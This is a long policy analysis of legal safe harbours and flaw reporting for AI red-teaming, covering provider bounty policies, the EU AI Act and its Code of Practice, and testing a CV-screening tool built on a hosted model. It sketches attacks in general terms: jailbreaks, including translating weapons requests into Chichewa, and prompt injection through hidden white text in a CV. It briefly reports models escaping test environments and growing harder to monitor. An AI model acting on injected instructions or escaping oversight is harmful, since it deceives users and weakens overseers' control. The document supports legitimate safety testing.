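A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't ensure that their findings reach the people who can fix the flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, addresses this problem. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers at the time tended either to email the developer and hear nothing more, or to post the flaw on social media.

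The 2025 proposal includes a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also include how often they occur. Developers need this information because a model may give a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts or every second time, whereas software bugs usually appear every time someone follows the same steps.

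The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to every affected company, set a publication date and handle requests for more time. Companies would also accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. Longpre and Appel want each company to promise not to sue unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's testing rules, so researchers would no longer have to prove their good faith first.

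Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it in July. Only six questions are compulsory. At launch, the tool could deliver reports to just a few organisations, and users had to download the report and send it to the rest themselves. One of those few is the CERT Coordination Center. Its experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

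In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little sign that AI developers passed reports on to competitors. The paper warns that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports. It also rejects reports involving sexual images of children, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime, and tells people where to take them instead. FLARE-AI offers its users no legal protection, which still has to come from AI developers.

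### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January as a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. It extends to unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards, which most security policies leave out. A company that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- take no legal action over it
- give researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service
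- support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

HackerOne's guidance is more generous to researchers than many companies' policies. Under the guidance, protection should apply from the start of the research, rather than from when a researcher accepts terms while submitting a report. The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice in security research.

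HackerOne's safe-harbour promise applies only to AI systems that the company making it owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, the hospital can authorise attacks on its own filters but cannot waive OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards. Adopting the promise also does not change the scope of a company's bounty programme, so a company could display HackerOne's badge while its programme excluded its main model.

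HackerOne's safe harbour mainly protects researchers from legal action. Its exemption from terms of service would remove the usual ground for a ban, but HackerOne mentions no right to keep an account, appeal a suspension or regain access. A researcher whose prompts trip an automatic filter could therefore be locked out of a system its owner has authorised them to test.

Model providers seem slow to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but names no company as an adopter. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, the field for the AI safe harbour is empty. The same field is empty for the older disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed that day, although that programme did carry HackerOne's safe harbour for conventional security research. The empty field does not show that Anthropic refused the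 AI safe harbour, but the new policy excludes jailbreaks and leaves Anthropic to judge good faith, which is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's guidance. OpenAI runs its bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd.

### What providers' own policies protect

Companies have opened more ways to report harmful outputs since 2024, but their legal promises still centre on security flaws.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers, but welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. The promise therefore probably doesn't cover the testing a researcher did to find a jailbreak, even if they report it as invited.

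Anthropic's terms for reporting jailbreaks are more open for some dangers than for others. Its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can contribute to it without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The paid bounty described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed.

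OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" on its disclosure page and sets the detailed rules in its bounty programme. In March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). This covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, although the usage policy now forbids extracting protected reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns such as OpenAI's confidential biology bounty.

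| Company | Reporting harmful outputs and jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email for any safety problem; public form for biological threats; open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5; confidential bounty |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks only in confidential bounties; other flaws that directly harm users case by case |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for illegal content; its bounty covers some prompt attacks but not harmful content |
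| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email; excluded from its bounty |

AI providers may not respond to reports of flaws even when they give an email address for them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this lack of response, because a record that a company knew about a flaw could help someone who later sues it for negligence.

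### A dangerous answer in a little-used language

Suppose a university researcher in Malawi asks several chatbots, in English and in Chichewa, how much paracetamol to give a small child. The English answers are sound, but in Chichewa one model recommends a dangerous overdose in 30 of 200 attempts. The researcher has not tried to trick the model and only wants the error fixed.

A researcher testing Claude can email Anthropic. The legal safe harbour doesn't cover problems with the content of answers, but this gap matters little because plain questions about medicine don't violate the circumvention clause and Anthropic has no general ban on safety testing.

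The tester is in a worse position if the model is OpenAI's, because the questions may count as unsolicited safety testing. The Safety Bug Bounty might accept the report as a flaw with a direct path to user harm, since a parent could follow the advice. But OpenAI also wants "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It could quickly add a warning to answers about doses, but making the model reliable in Chichewa could take much more training. Even if OpenAI paid a reward, that would not necessarily mean it agreed that it had solicited the tests.

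A researcher who found that Google's Gemini gave unsafe answers in a particular language could use a feedback button to mark each answer as unsafe, but couldn't use it to explain that the problem affects the whole language. If several companies' models made the same mistake, each company would need a report. FLARE-AI could prepare a single report for all of them.

The 2024 proposal would protect this researcher because a university can vouch for the project. HackerOne's promise would too, if the provider had adopted it and included the model in its programme. But the usual 90-day wait before disclosure would be a mistake here. Secrecy protects users when attackers could exploit a flaw, but a parent can follow bad medical advice without any attacker being involved. The quickest protection is a public warning not to trust the model on medicine in Chichewa. A good safe harbour would let researchers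 issue such warnings immediately and reserve the delay for flaws that help attackers.

The delay would make sense if the researcher had instead translated requests for weapons into Chichewa and got answers that the model refuses to give in English. Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid this kind of jailbreak without permission. Anthropic would accept a report of it through its public form only if the jailbreak worked across many harmful requests and concerned biological threats. OpenAI would accept a report only from someone already admitted to a suitable private bounty programme.

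### Objections to safe harbours

Attackers would certainly try to claim protection. As with any research exception, the promise to keep accounts open is riskier than the promise not to sue, and the 2024 proposal relies on registration to limit that risk. An extortionist can claim to be a researcher but would find it harder to get a university to confirm it. Registration is a good safeguard for dangerous subjects, though it excludes people without an institution. Providers could exclude fewer people by requiring registration only for jailbreaks and dangerous topics, and letting anyone ask plain questions about medicine or test for bias without registering.

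*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong. A government may well find a jailbreak by itself, but an amateur may depend on methods that others have published.

Good faith is also hard to verify. Anthropic reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith, which gives little assurance to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. HackerOne asks the two sides to agree and otherwise to follow best practice, but it names no one to settle disputes, and best practice is less established for AI than for software. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers' views varied widely even on whether to notify a company before publishing. The independent reviewer in Longpre and colleagues' appeals process is a better solution, provided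 companies accept the reviewer's decisions.

Publishing a jailbreak can spread it to people who want to misuse models, and the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They also argue that stricter secrecy can backfire, because some people who refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement post their jailbreaks on X. Their compromise works well for a jailbreak that companies can block. But if a flaw affects many models and nobody knows how to fix it, no organisation yet has clear authority to decide when to tell the public.

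Finally, a company can withdraw its promise. Anthropic may change its disclosure policy at any time. The old terms still cover flaws that researchers have already disclosed, but they don't protect a researcher who is mid-study and has disclosed nothing yet. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal is better because it protects the research itself. Companies can still end the AI safe harbour for future work, but only by going through HackerOne's staff.

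A law would be more durable. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked the US Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to cover AI. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. In Europe, the Code of Practice already contains some terms against retaliation, but they apply only to providers that sign it.

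## What the AI Act and its Code of Practice require of providers

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test their most capable models, but not to let outsiders test them. Providers that sign the Code of Practice also commit to using outside evaluators and not retaliating against them. This promise probably covers only evaluators the provider has selected, so an independent tester with an ordinary account gains little from it. However, the law requires providers to give the European Commission's own experts access.

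The AI Act is binding, and so is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the European Commission evaluates models. The Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission also publishes guidance on how it intends to apply the rules, but this guidance does not bind courts.

### Documenting usage policies

Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires them to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The official list of what the documentation must contain, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, includes "the acceptable use policies applicable". Providers must also give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that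 build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires that documentation to include usage policies too.

These duties require providers to disclose a policy, but neither annex limits what the policy may forbid. A provider that bans all outside testing can therefore comply by documenting the ban. Article 53 requires the documentation given to downstream providers to help them meet their own obligations under the Act, some of which involve testing, but it does not expressly require the provider to permit those tests.

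Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. To qualify, a model needs a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it, and its weights must be public. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 seems to meet the first condition. Meta's Llama licence may not, because it restricts use.

### The duty to test

The duty to test applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. According to European Commission guidance, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they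 warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Providers of these models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. Annex XI requires providers to describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", where applicable. The most natural reading is that a provider can use its own staff if their testing meets the required standard.

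Providers that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they meet the same obligations by other adequate means. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model.

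The Commission can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation. It may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Under the implementing regulation, it can also demand access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years.

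In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence of an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if the discussions are not sufficient. This is guidance, so it does not prevent the AI Office from using its formal powers sooner.

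### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked dozens of companies for information by 1 September.

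The requests were more pressing because they followed the summer's hacking incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, "external evaluation" and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report for the remark. Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's mention of external evaluation is the clearest public sign that the AI Office is looking at how providers use outside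 testers, though nobody has published the questions.

It is unclear how far the Act covers incidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape a test environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt the reach of the Commission's powers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model under test falls outside the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. Its case would be stronger if a version of the model was already on sale.

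*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and some members of the European Parliament called on EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests the Commission had only asked for information so far. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the strictest obligations depend heavily on what providers declare about themselves.

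Staffing may limit how many claims the AI Office can check. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for that team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a separate recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget.

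### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk, and it contains all the commitments on outside evaluators.

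The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Because that is the chapter relevant to testing, its testing commitments under the code are the same as OpenAI's.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. These companies still have to comply with Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not promised to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators.

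The Commission describes the Code in its guidance as creating no new obligations, but the AI Office focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### When a provider needs outside evaluators

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified independent external evaluators test a model. This testing is part of the full risk assessment they carry out before release and repeat after some major changes.

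The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. To use it, a provider must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk
- the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
- no known difference between the models, such as a weaker safeguard, would materially raise the risk.

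Providers apply this exception to each risk separately. If a new model is better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at biology, the provider may need outside evaluators only for hacking. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify for every risk, but a new flagship rarely should.

The reference model does not have to have passed an outside evaluation itself. A model released before the Code's publication, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, can serve if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This makes the exception easier to use, but today's leading models are so much more capable than those from early 2025 that such comparisons should rarely exempt them.

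Under the second exception, a provider can go ahead without an outside evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A provider that used a late or badly advertised search as an excuse would be breaking this commitment, but the AI Office might find that hard to prove.

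Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which must justify any decision not to use outside evaluators or, if the provider used them, explain why it chose them. The public may learn much less, because signatories only have to publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### Who qualifies and what access they get

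Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and suitable information security. They must agree to protect confidential information if their work requires access to it. A PhD, relevant publications or three years' work in the field can help show expertise, so non-academics can qualify.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but it doesn't define dependence. A contract that supplied most of an evaluator's income would probably create dependence, though a single payment for a project probably would not. On this reading, a very large firm could do substantial business with a provider and still count as independent of it. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions would rule that out. The AI Office has held a workshop on qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's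 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

The Code also contains separate commitments on outside evaluators after release. The table compares them with those for the full risk assessment.

| | Full risk assessment | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Provider appoints qualified evaluators | Provider chooses applicants using published criteria |
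| Model versions | Those needed for the tests, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Other access | Reasoning, internal activity and relevant training data, as appropriate | Reasoning, if available |
| Time | Enough for the method; at least 20 business days is suitable for most | Not specified |
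| Cost | Provider supplies adequate computing resources | Free access |
| Exceptions | Similarly safe model; failed search for evaluators | Similarly safe model |
| Promise not to retaliate | None stated | Yes, on five conditions |

The 20 business days are an example rather than a strict minimum, but they are far longer than the three days Apollo Research had with a near-final GPT-6 Astra. Apollo may not have been the only outside evaluator of that model, so its short access does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code.

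During the full risk assessment, providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission. This keeps providers from learning the test questions and adjusting the model to pass. After release, providers may use evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but they need express permission to train on the prompts or answers.

### Protection against retaliation

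After release, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the independent external evaluators because of their tests or the publication of their findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account, so this combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. It applies as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
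- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and handle any data they do access carefully
- do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the provider's published disclosure procedure.

The provider cannot use that procedure to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about half the 90 calendar days usual in software security, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the finding would materially increase the systemic risk. A new jailbreak for biological weapons might justify a longer delay, but sparing the provider embarrassment would not.

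This limit may conflict with OpenAI's sample contract terms, which keep outputs from non-public versions confidential. The Code requires signatories to give evaluators a non-public version, the one with the fewest safeguards. If OpenAI applied those terms to evaluators working under this part of the Code, it could block publication for much longer than 30 business days. The limit helps less with research on models a company uses only internally, because these post-release commitments concern models on the market.

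The Code doesn't name anyone to decide whether an evaluator has met the conditions. The condition on public safety could cause disputes, since a test of whether a model helps people make weapons may produce dangerous instructions. An evaluator who keeps the instructions secure has a good argument that the test created no significant risk, but the provider might disagree.

Enforcing the promise could be difficult too. The Act has no rule on retaliation against evaluators, so the Commission probably couldn't fine a provider for retaliation alone. It could treat retaliation as a sign that the provider was no longer following the Code, and ask for other proof of compliance with Article 55. An evaluator could report retaliation through the complaint tool that the AI Office has launched, according to Mätzler, but would have no obvious right to compensation under the Code.

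### What changed during the drafting

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, asked signatories to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model. Under the final version, outside evaluators only test the model, and the provider judges the overall systemic risk itself. An outside assessment of systemic risk could also have considered who might misuse the model, how much harm they could do and whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

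The third draft called for a research programme giving outsiders free API access for exploratory assessments after a model's release, and it included a promise not to retaliate. The final version keeps the free access and the promise, but presents outside testing as a way to help the provider monitor systemic risks. A provider could use this wording to reject a proposal that did not address a risk it had already identified, although the Code separately encourages open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

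The AI Office intends to review the Code at least every two years, so these commitments could change again by the middle of 2027.

### Whether outsiders have a right to test

The Act gives outsiders no right to test a model. Article 55 makes providers responsible for testing, and Annex XI allows them to do it internally. EU lawmakers gave researchers a right of access in the Digital Services Act but included nothing similar in Article 55, so it is hard to argue that the AI Act implies one.

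The Code improves outsiders' chances of getting access but doesn't guarantee it. Signatories must publish criteria for applicants and provide access to an "adequate number" of evaluators after release. Providers still choose which applicants to accept, and the Code sets no minimum number and gives no right of appeal. A rejected researcher could complain to the AI Office that the criteria were unsuitable or that the provider had accepted too few evaluators.

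The subject of the research also matters. The Code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but these count as systemic only if they are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely.

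A researcher might find that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of paracetamol in Chichewa. This mistake could kill someone, but it may not count as a systemic risk because weak models make the same kind of mistake. The same is probably true of what a journalist finds by asking about extreme dieting, and of what many bias audits find. The Code therefore helps testers most when they study the dangers that give providers the strongest reasons to control access, and least when their tests are harmless.

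The promise not to retaliate probably covers only testers the provider has selected, although the wording leaves some doubt. The promise comes directly after the paragraphs on selecting evaluators and giving them access, and one of its conditions refers to "their access". But the term "independent external", read in isolation, could describe any academic who does not depend on the provider. The Code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours protecting more people.

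### Whether bans on testing conflict with the Code

A provider can ban unauthorised testing and still follow the Code, as long as it authorises the evaluators it selects. It would conflict with the Code if it applied its ordinary usage policy to those evaluators, for example by suspending one for jailbreaks the provider had agreed to.

The Code treats some restrictions on users as safety measures. Its examples include limiting API access to vetted users and collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions. A provider that decides a model's risks are unacceptable can respond by tightening its usage restrictions. Providers could cite these provisions to defend a ban on jailbreaking.

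OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is harder to reconcile with other examples in the Code. When signatories monitor a model after release, they must consider methods such as community-driven evaluations, public leaderboards, bug bounties and support for independent researchers. Community evaluations depend largely on people who choose their own questions, so OpenAI would lose much of the information they provide if it strictly enforced its ban.

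OpenAI's ban is in tension with the Code's aims but does not clearly breach it. Providers have to take the examples into account but need not adopt every one, and OpenAI could run bounties and a research programme while keeping its ban. The AI Office could still ask whether the ban makes OpenAI's monitoring less effective, since that monitoring must be able to show when a risk has become unacceptable. This is an interpretation of the Code, and the published guidance on it does not address such bans.

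### Whether a provider's terms bind the Commission's experts

A provider's usage policy almost certainly cannot prevent the Commission's experts from carrying out a formal evaluation. Article 92 requires the provider to give access, and under the implementing regulation that access must be free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". "Other constraints" most naturally includes contract terms. A provider that required the experts to accept a ban on jailbreaking before testing its safeguards would risk a fine.

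The same rule could require a provider to turn off filters or raise limits on the number of prompts. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the experts' activity when necessary to protect the evaluation. Ordinary procedures that do not hinder the evaluation, such as a secure login, should still be acceptable.

The Commission normally selects experts through an open call. It considers whether they share ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Read literally, the rule would also cover an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, though the Commission presumably means paid work. Providers can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but they cannot veto the selection.

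In return, EU law requires experts to keep business secrets and other confidential information private, so they cannot publish their findings as freely as evaluators under the Code generally can. Experts are protected only if the Commission formally decides to request access. The implementing regulation does not cover an expert who experiments with a model through a personal account, where the provider's usual terms would apply.

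## Companies that must test what they build on someone else's model

A downstream provider, which builds another company's model into its own product, may be legally required to test the product but barred by contract from running some of the tests. The problem is most serious for products that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act makes the company that offers the finished product responsible for testing it, even if that company can't see inside the model or change its safeguards.

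### What a high-risk product must withstand

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces these rules.

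Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout the product's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in the Act's treatment of both. The Act also does not define an appropriate level, which makes it hard to apply in practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but for now each company has to decide what is appropriate and be ready to defend its decision.

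Providers of hiring software assess their own compliance and sign a declaration that the product meets the requirements. A company that skips a necessary test because its supplier forbids it still has to sign. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000.

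These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

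Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that hiring software and similar systems already on the market by the December 2027 date are exempt from the requirements unless they later change substantially. The regulation's wording is "significant changes in their designs". A company whose product runs on a hosted model may soon lose this exemption, because suppliers retire old models and a replacement could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

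Another rule that affects testing took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to products whether or not they are high-risk. Companies may not offer a system that foreseeably produces sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, which is hard to judge without attempting to do so. The regulation's preamble mentions red-teaming as a legitimate activity that national law may protect when the images concern children. This protects testers from the Act's prohibition but doesn't change their contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies both ban such content and make no exception for tests.

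### A hiring tool on a hosted model

Suppose a firm in Milan with 40 employees builds a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job advertisement and writes a summary for the recruiter. The tool sends the CVs to a hosted model through an API. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow such a tool if a person reviews its recommendations, and Anthropic also requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses AI. OpenAI bans classifying people by personal traits, so the firm should avoid personality scores.

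The table applies the two companies' usage policies to the tests the firm would need.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tool's scores with those of experienced recruiters | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score the same CV several times, then with typing errors or a new layout | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change only the name, age or gender on invented CVs | Probably allowed | Allowed |
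| Ask openly for something unlawful, such as ranking pregnant applicants last | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Hide an instruction in a CV that tells the tool to give it the top score | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jailbreak the underlying model to make it drop its refusals | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden without prior authorisation |

The first two tests are ordinary evaluations of accuracy and robustness. The third checks for discrimination, and OpenAI would object only if it regarded bias as a safety issue. Invented CVs are also the best choice legally. The omnibus lets companies use sensitive data about real people, such as their ethnicity, to detect bias, but only if synthetic data would not work and no other party can access the sensitive data. Sending it to OpenAI or Anthropic might break the second condition.

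The request about pregnant applicants involves no trick, so Anthropic's circumvention clause should not apply. Anthropic also bans discriminatory practices, but a test with invented applicants does not discriminate against anyone. OpenAI could treat the test as unsolicited safety testing, although the firm running it can point to OpenAI's advice that developers should red-team their applications.

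The hidden instruction, a prompt injection, matters most for this product. Any applicant could try it by typing white text on a white page. If it works, unqualified people rise to the top of the list, and Article 15 requires the tool to resist this kind of manipulation. The firm's strongest argument is that it is attacking its own rule, which tells the model to score only the applicant's qualifications. But OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models to resist injected instructions, so a successful test may defeat a supplier's safeguard too. Anthropic gives prompt injection as an example of what its clause covers, though the example concerns "harmful outputs", and an inflated score may not be one.

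The firm has less need to jailbreak the model. An applicant who uploads a CV and never sees the tool's output gains little by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. If the firm added a chat window for applicants, jailbreaking would become a foreseeable misuse, and the firm would have a much stronger reason to test for it.

It should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because Article 15 requires consistent performance over time. An update might make the model better at writing summaries but easier to fool with hidden text.

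### What the firm can do

The simplest step is to ask the supplier for written permission before building the product. The request should describe the test accounts, the attacks and how the firm will store the results. Because OpenAI's exceptions are specific, the request should also cover repeating the tests after each update. Neither company's usage policy sets a deadline for a reply, which could complicate a planned launch.

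A large bank might instead negotiate a contract that lets it attack its own application and protects its account during testing. A firm of 40 people probably has to accept the standard terms. Its bargaining position should improve in December 2027, when Article 25(4) begins to require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The omnibus added AI models to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers and introduced fines for breaches.

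That wording gives the firm a good argument that its supplier must permit the hidden-text test, because an agreement can hardly enable the firm to comply if it forbids a test the firm needs in order to comply. The supplier could reply that it has met its duty by sharing its own test results, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

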